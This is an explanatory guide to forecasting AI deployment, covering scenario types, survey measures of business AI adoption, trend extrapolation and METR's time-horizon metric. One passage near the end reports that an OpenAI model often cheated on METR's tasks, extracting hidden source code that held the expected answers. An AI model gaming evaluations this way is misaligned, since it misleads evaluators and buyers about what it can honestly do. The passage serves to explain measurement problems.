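# How to forecast the likely course of AI deployment

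## What a probable scenario is

Forecasting the deployment of artificial intelligence (AI) means working out how widely people and organisations will probably use AI systems, for which tasks, and how much autonomy the systems will have. Deployment is broader than adoption, which is one person's or firm's decision to use AI, and diffusion, which is the spread of adoption through a population over time. The subject draws on technology forecasting, economics and the psychology of judgment. A bank deciding how many call-centre staff to train for 2030 first needs to know what to expect, though it may also learn something from an account of the best or the worst that AI could bring.

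Forecasts, projections and scenarios are easy to confuse. A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen, with a probability or a range. A *projection* is a claim about what follows if certain assumptions hold, with no claim that they will. A *scenario* is a connected account of how a future could come about. Consider an imaginary bank whose AI system resolves 10% of customer calls without a person's help at the end of 2026. "There is a 55% chance that the system will resolve at least 40% of calls at the end of 2030" is a forecast. "If the share rises by five points a year, it will reach 30% at the end of 2030" is a projection, and it stays correct even if the share doesn't rise at that rate. A scenario could be a page describing how a rival automates first, how customers complain and then get used to it, and how the bank follows in 2028.

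A probable scenario combines a story with a claim about how likely the story is. Specialists often keep the two apart, and a scenario has no probability until somebody assigns one. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), for example, sorts forecasting techniques into statistical and judgmental ones and places scenario analysis outside both, as an auxiliary.

### Possible, plausible, probable and preferred futures

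Voros notes in *The Futures Cone, use and history* (2017) that futurists have long spoken of possible, probable and preferable futures. Many add plausible futures as a fourth class. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) names all four but leaves the likelihood of its own scenarios out of scope.

A possible future is one that might happen, perhaps through knowledge that nobody has yet. It is possible that at the end of 2030 no bank will employ a person to answer customers, since no law of nature forbids it. But every bank would have to replace its systems, and every regulator would have to agree, within about four years, which does not fit what anyone knows about banks or regulators. A plausible future fits present understanding and is internally consistent. For example, the imaginary bank might hand over about 90% of its calls to AI and keep people for suspected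 fraud and bereavement. That future is plausible, but it might still have only a 15% chance of happening.

A probable future is one that the evidence favours, and the evidence is usually a current trend. For the bank, it might be that the system answers routine questions about balances and lost cards while staff handle the rest. A preferred future is one that somebody wants. The bank's shareholders may want the 90%, and so may a customer who has just waited forty minutes, but the staff may not. They could all agree on every probability and still disagree about what they want, so a forecaster has to keep the two judgments separate.

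### The most likely outcome, the middle one and the average

"Probable" has an ambiguity of its own. It can mean "more likely than not", or it can mean "more likely than any rival", and an outcome can easily be the second without being the first. Suppose the bank's forecaster reduces the uncertainty to five outcomes:

| Share of calls the AI system resolves alone, end of 2030 | Probability (invented) |
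|---|---|
| 20% | 0.15 |
| 30% | 0.30 |
| 40% | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.15 |

The *mode* is the most likely value, 30%. The *median* is 40%, the value at which the running total of probability, counted up from the lowest outcome, passes one half. The *mean* weights every outcome by its probability, and comes to 0.15 × 20 + 0.30 × 30 + 0.20 × 40 + 0.20 × 60 + 0.15 × 90 = 45.5%. It is the highest of the three because the 15% chance of 90% pulls it up. The mean suits someone adding up costs over many similar call centres, but it matches none of the five outcomes, so it can't be written up as a scenario.

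A narrative usually describes the mode, the single most likely outcome. Here the mode has a probability of 0.30, so the best single guess has a 70% chance of being wrong. Each of the other outcomes is less likely, but together they are more likely than the mode. A full story is even less likely to be right than a single number, because every detail in it could also be wrong.

The mode also depends on how finely the forecaster divides the outcomes. Merging the last two rows into "more than half" makes that entry, at 0.35, the most likely in the table, although nobody has learned anything new about the bank. Because a vague scenario is nearly always more likely than a precise one, a *central scenario* is best defined as the one the forecaster thinks more likely than any other *of similar detail*. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think futures that mix good and bad outcomes are more likely than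 either utopia or catastrophe. They are probably right, but "mixed" covers a very wide range of futures. Their example, in which people live much longer while AI displaces labour and widens inequality, is much less likely than mixed futures as a whole.

### Capability, deployment and social change

Some disagreements about AI's future arise because people are forecasting different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, separates three stages. A capability exists when some AI system first has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Operational deployment comes when firms build the capability into widely used products or workflows. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states become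 measurable at a significant scale. In the call-centre example, a system would first be able to handle a difficult call, then banks would use it, and then national statistics would show a fall in clerical employment.

Computer scientists typically forecast when a capability will exist, while economists typically forecast when it will transform the economy. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. They use AGI to mean a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Both forecasts may be right, because they conflict only if one adds a claim about how long the stages after the capability exists will take.

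The evidence on that question is thin. American manufacturing waited two to four decades between first adopting electricity and seeing productivity gains across the sector. By contrast, Sarma and colleagues point out that software can spread almost instantly, and that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. But ChatGPT's growth shows how quickly people can start using a released product, while the history of electrification shows how long it can take for use to produce a measurable economic result. A technology could spread very quickly and still be slow to produce that result.

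Survey results can be misread in a similar way. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" was 2047, and for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues list this 69-year gap as an effect of how the survey framed its questions, which makes it a poor measure of how long deployment takes, although elsewhere they lean towards treating it as the experts' estimate of that delay. Language models drafted most of their report's text and its human authors checked it, which is another reason to take the figures from the original surveys. The 2047 median marks a point of even odds, which need not be the most likely year.

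Which stage to forecast depends on the decision the forecast is meant to inform. A dangerous capability can do harm before many people use it, so security measures have to be based on the first stage. Changes to labour and education policy can wait until there are signs of the third.

### The surprise-free projection

People wanted a single reasonable account of the future, neither utopian nor disastrous, long before they began forecasting AI. Kahn and Wiener (1967), policy researchers at the Hudson Institute, tried to give one for the last third of the twentieth century in *Toward the Year 2000*. They listed thirteen long-term trends that seemed likely to continue, including urbanisation, rising affluence and the accumulation of scientific knowledge. They also grouped the major events since 1900 into thirty-three-year blocks to see what had changed between them, and projected quantities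 such as population and national product.

Kahn and Wiener then built a "surprise-free" projection, one that "seems less surprising than any other specific possibility", from extrapolations that grew continuously out of the present. This is nearly the definition of a mode, with surprise in place of probability. The projection also took account of the theory and evidence behind current expectations, and it gave a world population of 6.4 billion in 2000, where simple extrapolation gave about 7.2 billion. They arranged eight variations around the resulting "Standard World", some more integrated, some more inward-looking, and some in greater disarray.

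By their own account, the least surprising future was more likely to be false than true. Their projection left out war, revolution, famine and depression, the kinds of event that had dominated the century until then, and they thought hardly anyone in 1900 or 1933 would have foreseen most of those. They wrote that a third of a century without big surprises would itself be very surprising. They also admitted that over such a span, often no course of events stands out as more probable than the rest, so the choice among them becomes almost arbitrary.

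The Standard World for 2000 was largely false. It included a Soviet Union of 350 million people, along with East Germany and Czechoslovakia, but none of the three states still existed by then. Kahn and Wiener also listed a hundred innovations that they thought almost certain by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that a review judged fewer than half of them good and timely, but about 80% of those in computers and communication. One possible explanation is that computing had steadier trends to extend than other fields did, though a list of a hundred items is not enough to confirm this.

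Kahn and Martel (1974) used the method again in *Hudson Standard World #1*, which offered a "surprise-free, largely business-as-usual projection" for 1975 to 2000. They asked readers to treat it as a heuristic device instead of a prediction. They would not be surprised if things turned out differently, but would be much less surprised if events ran roughly as described. This is a coherent description of a mode, but it is hard for readers to keep in mind a few pages later, when they learn that Japan is likely to overtake the United States in national product per head by 1985.

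### A worst case taken for a baseline

The phrase "business as usual" caused a sharper dispute in climate science. RCP8.5 is the highest in a set of emissions pathways used in climate models, and its number is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. Many readers took it to show what would happen if the world carried on as before. In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) urged their colleagues to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome, arguing that more realistic baselines lead to better policy.

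Other researchers objected, for different reasons. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, responded on the day the article came out, noting that an earlier piece by Hausfather had put the likely warming from business as usual at about 3°C, rather than the usually cited 3 to 5°C, and that a newspaper column dismissive of rapid emission cuts had relied on that piece. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *Reply to Hausfather and Peters*, called RCP8.5 "neither problematic nor misleading", arguing that it tracked cumulative carbon dioxide emissions. However, newer pathways with moderate emissions fit the near-term total much better than the newer high-emissions pathway does. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was content to drop the phrase "business as usual" but did not think doing so changed much of substance.

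Schmidt is right that a new label doesn't change the models, but it does change what readers conclude from them. A high-emissions pathway is useful for studying severe warming however probable it is, but its name misleads readers when it suggests a likelihood that nobody has estimated. The same thing happens with AI whenever someone extends a chart at its present slope and writes "if current trends continue" underneath. That phrase is an assumption, and estimating how likely the trend is to continue requires separate evidence.

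### What extreme cases are good for

Some scenario sets are not meant to be probable. In *Five Worlds of AI*, the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak deliberately picked extreme cases. In "AI-Fizzle", progress stalls and AI disappoints much as nuclear power did. In "Futurama", AI brings a revolution on the scale of the industrial one but remains a tool, and the results are mostly good. "AI-Dystopia" starts from similar technical assumptions but ends in surveillance, mass job losses and the enrichment of a tiny elite. In the last two worlds, AI systems improve themselves without human help. They look after humanity in "Singularia" and destroy it in "Paperclipalypse".

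Aaronson and Barak assign no probabilities to their five scenarios. They think the real future may be a mixture of them or something outside all five, so it would be a mistake to give each a one-in-five chance. The scenarios are useful for exposing assumptions, such as those behind views on regulation. In Futurama, regulation would work somewhat like the testing of new drugs and would aim to stop power from concentrating in a few hands. In Singularia it would be unnecessary, and in Paperclipalypse ordinary rules could at best cause a short delay. Two people who disagree about a proposed law may expect different worlds, or they may expect the same world and judge it differently, since Aaronson and Barak accept that one person's Futurama could be another's AI-Dystopia.

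There is also a serious argument for giving unlikely futures priority. Sarma and colleagues want planners to concentrate on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, as defence planners do when they prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its odds. They also warn against anchoring plans on comfortable futures that merely seem probable. This is a sound way to decide what to prepare for. But preparation costs money, and planners need at least a rough idea of how likely each contingency is to divide a budget sensibly among several.

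### The order of the work

A forecaster of AI deployment starts by choosing a question that can later be settled by measurement and finding out where things stand today. The forecaster then examines trends in what AI systems can do and what they cost, and estimates how fast people and firms will adopt them and how that use will affect the economy. Governments, institutions, public opinion and the choices of those who design and deploy the systems can all speed up or slow down this process. It makes sense to assign probabilities to the outcomes and write the scenario only after considering these factors. The forecaster later checks the scenario against events and revises it.

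## Choosing what to forecast and finding the starting point

"AI will be everywhere by 2030" is hard to prove wrong because it doesn't specify where AI has to be or how much use would count. To turn it into a forecast, a forecaster has to choose a population, a quantity, a date and a source that will settle the answer. The population could be adults, firms or hospitals, and the quantity could be the share that have ever tried AI or the share that use it every day. "By 2030" could mean the first day of that year or the last. One question that specifies all four is "What share of US businesses with employees will have used AI in any business function, according to the Census Bureau's last survey period of 2030?"

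Two people with opposite views of AI could agree today on what would answer that question. But the answer wouldn't show how much each firm uses AI. A restaurant whose owner asks a chatbot to reword the menu counts the same as a bank that hands most of its calls to AI. A bank planning its call-centre staff would rather know what share of calls its rivals will automate, but nobody publishes that figure. Forecasters usually have to settle for a quantity that is reasonably relevant to the decision and that a reliable body will keep measuring.

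A threshold alone does not make a question measurable. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to reassess their plans when certain observable events occur, such as AI systems "substantially" automating more than 50% of AI research. Two honest observers could disagree about whether that had happened until somebody defines "substantially" and measures how much research meets the definition.

### What each measure counts

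The easiest question to ask is whether a firm uses AI at all, but the answer doesn't distinguish among the firms that do. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* gives three figures for small and medium-sized businesses, any of which could be reported as the adoption rate: 88% had used AI at some point, 74% used it at least occasionally and 44% used it frequently.

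Regular use can also take up very little time. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI and that more than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, which is less than 4% of a forty-hour week.

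The share of tasks done with AI is closer to what economists need, but much harder to collect. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, provides a partial measure. Among US firms that used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often in sales and marketing. But a function counts if the firm uses AI in any part of it, so three functions could mean ten minutes a day or most of the firm's work. The paper also reports that employees used AI for work in 23% of firms, although only 18% of firms reported using it in a business function. Some staff evidently use chatbots without the firm having decided on it, and the manager who answers the survey may not know.

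Spending has the advantage that accountants record it. But many AI tools are free or nearly free, and falling prices can hide rising use. Some of the largest totals also have little to do with deployment. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts global corporate investment in AI at $582 billion in 2025, but about $214 billion of that was mergers and acquisitions, which can change a company's owner without deploying any system.

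The number of AI users depends on how a user is defined. According to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026), 57% of Americans have used AI tools. The underlying Census Bureau survey of June 2025 asked adults whether anyone in their household had done so in the past two months, so it counts adults who haven't used AI themselves but live with someone who has. No single measure covers every aspect of AI use, so *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), from the UK government's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, separately reports the share of staff using AI, the business areas involved, the frequency of use and the money spent.

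### Why surveys disagree

According to Stanford HAI, 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in at least one business function in 2025. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports a Census Bureau figure of about 18% of US firms at the end of that year. The Bureau also asks about use "in any of its business functions", but only in the last two weeks, which lowers its figure somewhat. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in who answers the surveys.

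The 88% is a share of respondents to a worldwide survey by the consulting firm McKinsey. The survey's lowest revenue band is "under $100 million", which would include nearly every firm in the United States. The Census Bureau counts each firm once, whatever its size, and most firms are small. If nine firms have 5 employees each, a tenth has 455, and only the tenth uses AI, then 10% of firms use AI but 91% of employees work for a firm that does. Weighting the real data by employment raises the Bureau's figure from 18% to 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

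Firm size explains only part of the difference between surveys. The programmer Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the Bureau's six latest surveys up to early October 2026 and found that 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI. That is less than half of McKinsey's figure from the year before. A survey of small firms can also give a very high figure, depending on which firms it reaches. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 people who had completed the bank's training programme for small businesses. The survey found that 86% of their firms used AI, compared with 23% of firms with one to four employees in Willison's averages. Owners who sign up for a business course are probably keener than most to try new tools.

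| Source | Who or what it covers | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen, from Census Bureau data, end of 2025 | US firms, each counted once | Use in any business function in the last two weeks | 18% |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, from November 2025 | The same firms, weighted by employment | The same | 32% |
| Allen, from a population survey, November 2025 | US individuals | Use of generative AI for work | 41% |
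| Yotzov and colleagues, 2026 | Firms in four countries, as reported by executives | Active use by the firm | 69% |
| The Tribune, August 2026 | Graduates of a Goldman Sachs programme | Use by the business | 86% |
| Stanford HAI, from McKinsey, 2025 | Respondents worldwide | Use in at least one function | 88% |

The Bureau's survey is voluntary too, so it can also have this problem. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) explains how statisticians reweight the replies to correct for differences in response by state, sector and size. They can't correct for enthusiasm about AI. But many of the survey's 24 questions are about matters such as performance, hiring and demand, so an interest in AI gives a firm little reason to reply.

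Each of these figures may be accurate for its own population. Taking the starting point from one survey and the expected end point from another is a mistake, because the forecast could then show a rise from a fifth of firms in 2026 to nine-tenths in 2030 even if no firm changed what it does.

### How much the systems do on their own

Some surveys now ask about agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026), a software vendor's digest, reports results from McKinsey's survey of August 2026. Among respondents from companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their companies were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among those from smaller companies, the share stayed at 22%. In the 2025 results that Stanford HAI reproduces, the share scaling agents was below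 10% in nearly every business function. These results are compatible with the higher company-wide figures because a company that scales agents only in its IT department counts toward the company-wide share but toward the share for only one function. The figures also depend on respondents' own judgment that their companies are "scaling" agents.

Autonomy is even harder to measure. Deloitte, another consulting firm, surveyed 3,500 business leaders in 25 countries. IO+'s *AI is reshaping work, but businesses are slow to adapt* (2026) reports that 40% of the organisations let AI decide or act without human approval "to some or a moderate extent". That could describe a retailer whose chatbot issues small refunds or a lender whose system turns down mortgages. In the Census data, by contrast, 66% of users relied on AI only to help people with tasks.

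AI companies can observe how people use their products without relying on anyone's memory. Anthropic sorts conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service, into automation, in which a person hands over a task, and augmentation, in which the person works on it with the system. Stanford HAI reports that automation's share rose from 41% in January 2025 to 49% in August, then fell to 45% in November. It concludes that automation is becoming more prevalent, but four readings, with a fall at the end, are weak evidence of a trend. A change in the product or its customers could produce the same movement. The data also leave out rival products and firms that build Claude into their own software.

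A statistic can also mislead when readers mistake its denominator. Close to 40% of Claude use in 2025 involved computer and mathematical tasks, but that share could be the same whether programmers used Claude for 2% of their work or for 80%.

Microsoft estimates that 28.3% of the whole US population used AI in the second half of 2025, up from 26.3% in the first half. A survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 put the use of generative AI alone at 53%, and Stanford HAI reports both figures. A company can measure the use of its own products but has to infer the use of everyone else's, so a series like Microsoft's is probably better for tracking changes in AI use than for establishing how many people use it.

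### The break in the Census series

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the longest frequent record of AI use by US firms. Its sample is about 1.2 million businesses, divided into six panels (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) Data*, 2022). The Bureau contacts one panel every two weeks, so it contacts each firm once every twelve weeks.

In September 2023 the U.S. Census Bureau began asking businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". That autumn 3.8% of firms said yes, according to the Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023). The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, reports that the share rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. It also points out that the wording excluded many uses of AI. For example, a shop that used AI only for advertising and accounting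 could truthfully answer no.

In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question to "any of its business functions", and the first reading was 17.3%. If the old and new series are plotted as one, AI use appears to nearly double in two months. The two can't be joined cleanly, because a government shutdown had stopped the survey for six weeks and the Bureau has published no overlapping results. Multiplying the old figures by 1.7 would match the national totals on either side of the gap, but it doesn't fit large firms. Among firms with at least 250 employees, use rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% in February 2026, a factor of 2.5, and a few months of real growth can hardly account for the difference between 1.7 and 2.5. The old series is still useful for judging pace. Allen calculates that the adoption rate grew by 68% in the year to September 2025.

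The newer series has risen fairly steadily. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's copy of the Bureau's figures, gives 17.3% for the two weeks ending 16 November 2025, 21.8% for those ending 26 July 2026 and 24.6% for those ending 4 October. The share rose by 4.5 points in the first thirty-six weeks and by 2.8 points in the next ten. Growth could really have sped up, but the Bureau replaced its whole sample at the end of July, so part of the change may come from surveying different firms. Single readings also fluctuate. In early 2026 the share fell from 18.9% to 17.5% in two weeks and then recovered to 18.2%.

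The wording changed again on 19 October 2026, when the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", noting that this was formerly called AI, because an executive order had told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in the first survey after the change, while "yes" fell from 24.6% to 24.2%. Nobody has established the cause. Because "do not know" answers stay in the denominator, confusion can lower the published share even if no firm stops using AI. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share saying yes rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. The newest published share in Kent Applied's table, for the two weeks ending 1 November, is 25.0%.

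The Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, and so far their answers have predicted adoption well. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that about 9% of firms planned to use AI at the start of 2025, and that adoption matched this by the end of June. Around the end of 2025, 22% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, very close to the July reading. These two results are some reason to trust the survey six months ahead, but they are little help in forecasting adoption in 2030.

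A national average also hides large differences between industries. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the national share was 19.8% in spring 2026, but 39.7% among information businesses and about 14% in retail. A forecaster advising a retail chain should start from the retail figure.

### The question for the end of 2030

The running example from here on is the share of US firms that will use AI in any business function at the end of 2030. "US firms" means the businesses in the Bureau's survey. The survey covers only businesses with employees, so it excludes people who work alone. It also excludes farms, railways, religious organisations and government bodies. The number to forecast is the published percentage of firms that answer yes, with "do not know" answers counted in the denominator.

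The forecast is for the last two-week period that ends in 2030. The Bureau collects answers in the two weeks after the period they describe, and publications differ on which period they use to date the results. The 19.8% figure, for example, appears under 3 May in the Bureau's article and under 19 April in Kent Applied's table. The two-week difference matters little in a four-year forecast, but it could decide a bet on whether the share had passed 50%.

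The source is the Bureau's own data page. The Bureau reworded its survey question twice within a year, which suggests it may do so again by 2030. The forecast therefore needs a rule for rewordings. It remains valid if the Bureau changes its term for AI but still asks about use in any business function. If the Bureau narrows the survey question to some functions or ends the survey, the forecaster withdraws the forecast without scoring it.

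The starting readings are 18% in November 2025 and 22% at the end of July 2026, both rounded and eight months apart. The 18% is the pooled result of the surveys that began that November. That month's individual readings were slightly lower, at 17.3% and 17.2%, so the rounded figures understate the growth a little. The readings since August are left out of the starting data so that the forecaster can test a method on them before trusting it as far ahead as 2030.

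## Extending trends in capability and cost

The number of firms that use AI in 2030 will depend partly on what the systems can do by then and what they cost. Forecasters usually estimate both by extending a trend. They choose a series measured the same way for several years, take logarithms, choose a start date, fit a line and estimate how wrong it could be. They then look for physical or financial limits that could change the trend, and write down what evidence would show that it had broken.

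Technologies tend to improve by a steady percentage each year rather than a steady amount, so taking logarithms helps. A quantity that doubles at a steady rate curves upward on an ordinary chart, but its logarithms lie on a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time. Choosing how far back the data should go is harder. A long record may include conditions that no longer hold, while a short one makes it easy to mistake two good years for a lasting change.

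### How quickly the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well cost trends continue. They took the cost records of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and for each past year forecast later costs using only the data available at the time. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts, which reached up to twenty years ahead, with the actual costs.

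Their basic model is a *random walk with drift*:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n(t) is that year's random shock. An ordinary straight-line fit counts a bad year as a temporary departure from the line, but in a random walk the shock is permanent because the next year starts from wherever this one ended. The random-walk forecast therefore starts from the latest value of y and adds the estimated drift once for each year ahead.

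Such a forecast can go wrong because new shocks pile up, and also because the estimated drift is slightly off and the mistake repeats every year. Farmer and Lafond's formula combines the two:

E[(ε ÷ K)²] = (m − 1) ÷ (m − 3) × (τ + τ² ÷ m)

Here ε is the forecast error in logarithms, K is the typical size of a yearly shock (its standard deviation, estimated from the data), τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of past yearly changes used, and E means the average over many forecasts. The τ term comes from new shocks, and the τ² ÷ m term comes from error in the estimated drift. The fraction in front is needed because K is also estimated, and the estimate is poor when the record is short.

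With five yearly changes and a forecast five years ahead, the right-hand side is 2 × (5 + 5) = 20, so the typical error is √20, or about 4.5 times K. With twenty yearly changes, it is only about 2.6 times K. The logarithm of transistor costs fell by 0.50 a year, with a K of 0.24, so the central forecast for five years ahead is a twelvefold fall. With five years of data, one typical error either way gives a range of about fourfold to 36-fold. With twenty years of data, the range narrows to about sixfold to 23-fold.

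Real shocks also tend to persist. If half of each year's shock repeats the next year, Farmer and Lafond's extended formula gives a typical error about a quarter larger in the five-year case. They also found that the technologies that improved fastest improved least steadily, with K rising by about 0.76 for each unit of yearly improvement.

Their tests include technologies whose trends changed abruptly, which is reassuring. But they began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that hadn't improved significantly over the whole record, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. Someone forecasting partway through that record could not have known which ones to drop, so the method probably did somewhat better in these tests than it would have in practice.

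Forecasters can also predict cost from a possible cause of its decline. An *experience curve*, for example, ties cost to the total number of units ever produced. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds experience curves only slightly more accurate than simple time trends. The two methods usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. For AI, the time trend is easier to use because it doesn't require a separate forecast of production.

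### METR's time horizon, extended to 2028

The best-known trend in AI capability is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to do many of them and records how long they take. Each AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve for p, the chance of success:

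p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

In this curve, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which the chance of success is one half), and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures task difficulty, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading it as the time a system can work alone. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

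OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of about 3.5 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it calculated the doubling time over three periods. The end of 2028 is about 1,060 days after early February 2026, and dividing that by each doubling time gives the number of times to double the 12 hours.

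| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Doublings by end of 2028 | Projected 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 5.4 | about 510 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 8.1 | about 3,300 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 11.9 | about 46,000 hours |

At 2,000 working hours a year, the smallest result is about three months of one person's work and the largest is 23 years. Every row uses the same starting point and arithmetic, so the 90-fold spread comes entirely from the choice of window.

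Each fit also has its own error. METR's interval for the 131-day doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, which by itself gives anything from about 1,150 to 11,500 hours. The doubling times also predate a correction in March 2026, when METR found a modelling mistake that had raised the 50% horizons of recent models by more than those of older ones. METR (2026) reports that the correction, which the 12-hour figure already includes, lowered recent values by up to 20%. A 20% cut removes about a third of one doubling, out of roughly eight since the start of 2024, and would lengthen the 89-day doubling time by perhaps four days. A 93-day doubling time gives 32,000 hours at the end of 2028 instead of 46,000.

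Forecasters have some reason to use the shorter windows. The research organisation Epoch AI found that several measures of AI progress sped up in 2024, around the time companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A forecaster who starts a new window there can therefore cite a cause for the change. But reasoning models may have given only a one-off boost. Companies improve these models by reinforcement learning, in which a system practises on problems and a program rewards correct answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

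*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason for doubt. It reanalyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons were still only a few minutes long in early 2024, so some of the fast growth since then came from this easier range. The easier range can't explain all of the growth, because the best systems were already past 50 minutes by the time of the original study, and horizons kept growing quickly afterwards. A co-author of that study, writing for METR (2026), estimates that they grew about sixfold in the next nine months, doubling roughly every 106 days.

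Farmer and Lafond's formula can roughly estimate how uncertain the slowest projection is, even if its window is correct. The record since 2019 contains about seven yearly changes. If their link between speed and irregularity also held for AI, K would be about 1, and the typical error by the end of 2028 would be a factor of about 12 in either direction, giving a range from about 40 to 6,000 hours. Applying that link to AI is questionable, because a time horizon isn't a cost and none of their 53 technologies improved so fast. METR describes its original trend as smooth, which suggests a smaller K. The formula can't be used for the window since 2023, because it needs more than three yearly changes.

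### Why the series is hard to extend

All these calculations assume the 12-hour figure, which is also uncertain. Only 31 of METR's tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and none would take longer than 30 hours. METR timed people on 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. A few tasks can therefore change the result substantially. When METR excluded the tasks it had made public, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to just over seven hours. Fitting other reasonable curves to the data lowered the horizon by up to 35%. METR came to consider any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks.

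The trend's speed is more certain than its level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version, while the horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects every system equally shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope. However, the analysis could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, a bias that would change the slope.

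A 50% success rate is also a low standard for most work. At 80%, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was only about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at very similar rates, so the 131-day trend would bring the 80% horizon to about 320 hours at the end of 2028, compared with 3,300 hours for the 50% horizon. A company that needs 99% reliability has no published horizon to consult, and measuring one would take many more very short tasks.

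METR could not reliably measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it tested in June 2026, because the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The 50% horizon was about 11 hours when METR (2026) counted those attempts as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, when it left them out. METR considers none of these values robust. It usually counts cheating as failure, which is sensible for a buyer who wants honest work, but a model that cheats on a task may also be able to do it properly. At a doubling time of 131 days, the difference between 11 and 270 hours amounts to about twenty months of progress.

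METR has since moved to harder evaluations, which it published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), these include much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The systems did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

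A forecaster should start a new series from the new tasks rather than join it to the old one, for the same reason as with the reworded Census question. The old trend can still be tested. If horizons keep growing as they did, the best system of February 2027 should reach about 44 hours on the 196-day trend, 83 on the 131-day trend and 206 on the 89-day trend. These values are far enough apart that even a poor measurement could favour one over another, provided METR also runs some older systems on the new tasks to connect the two scales.

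### A steadier index

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems by combining results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning the best systems score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. An index can continue after individual benchmarks saturate, as long as new benchmarks overlap with old ones.

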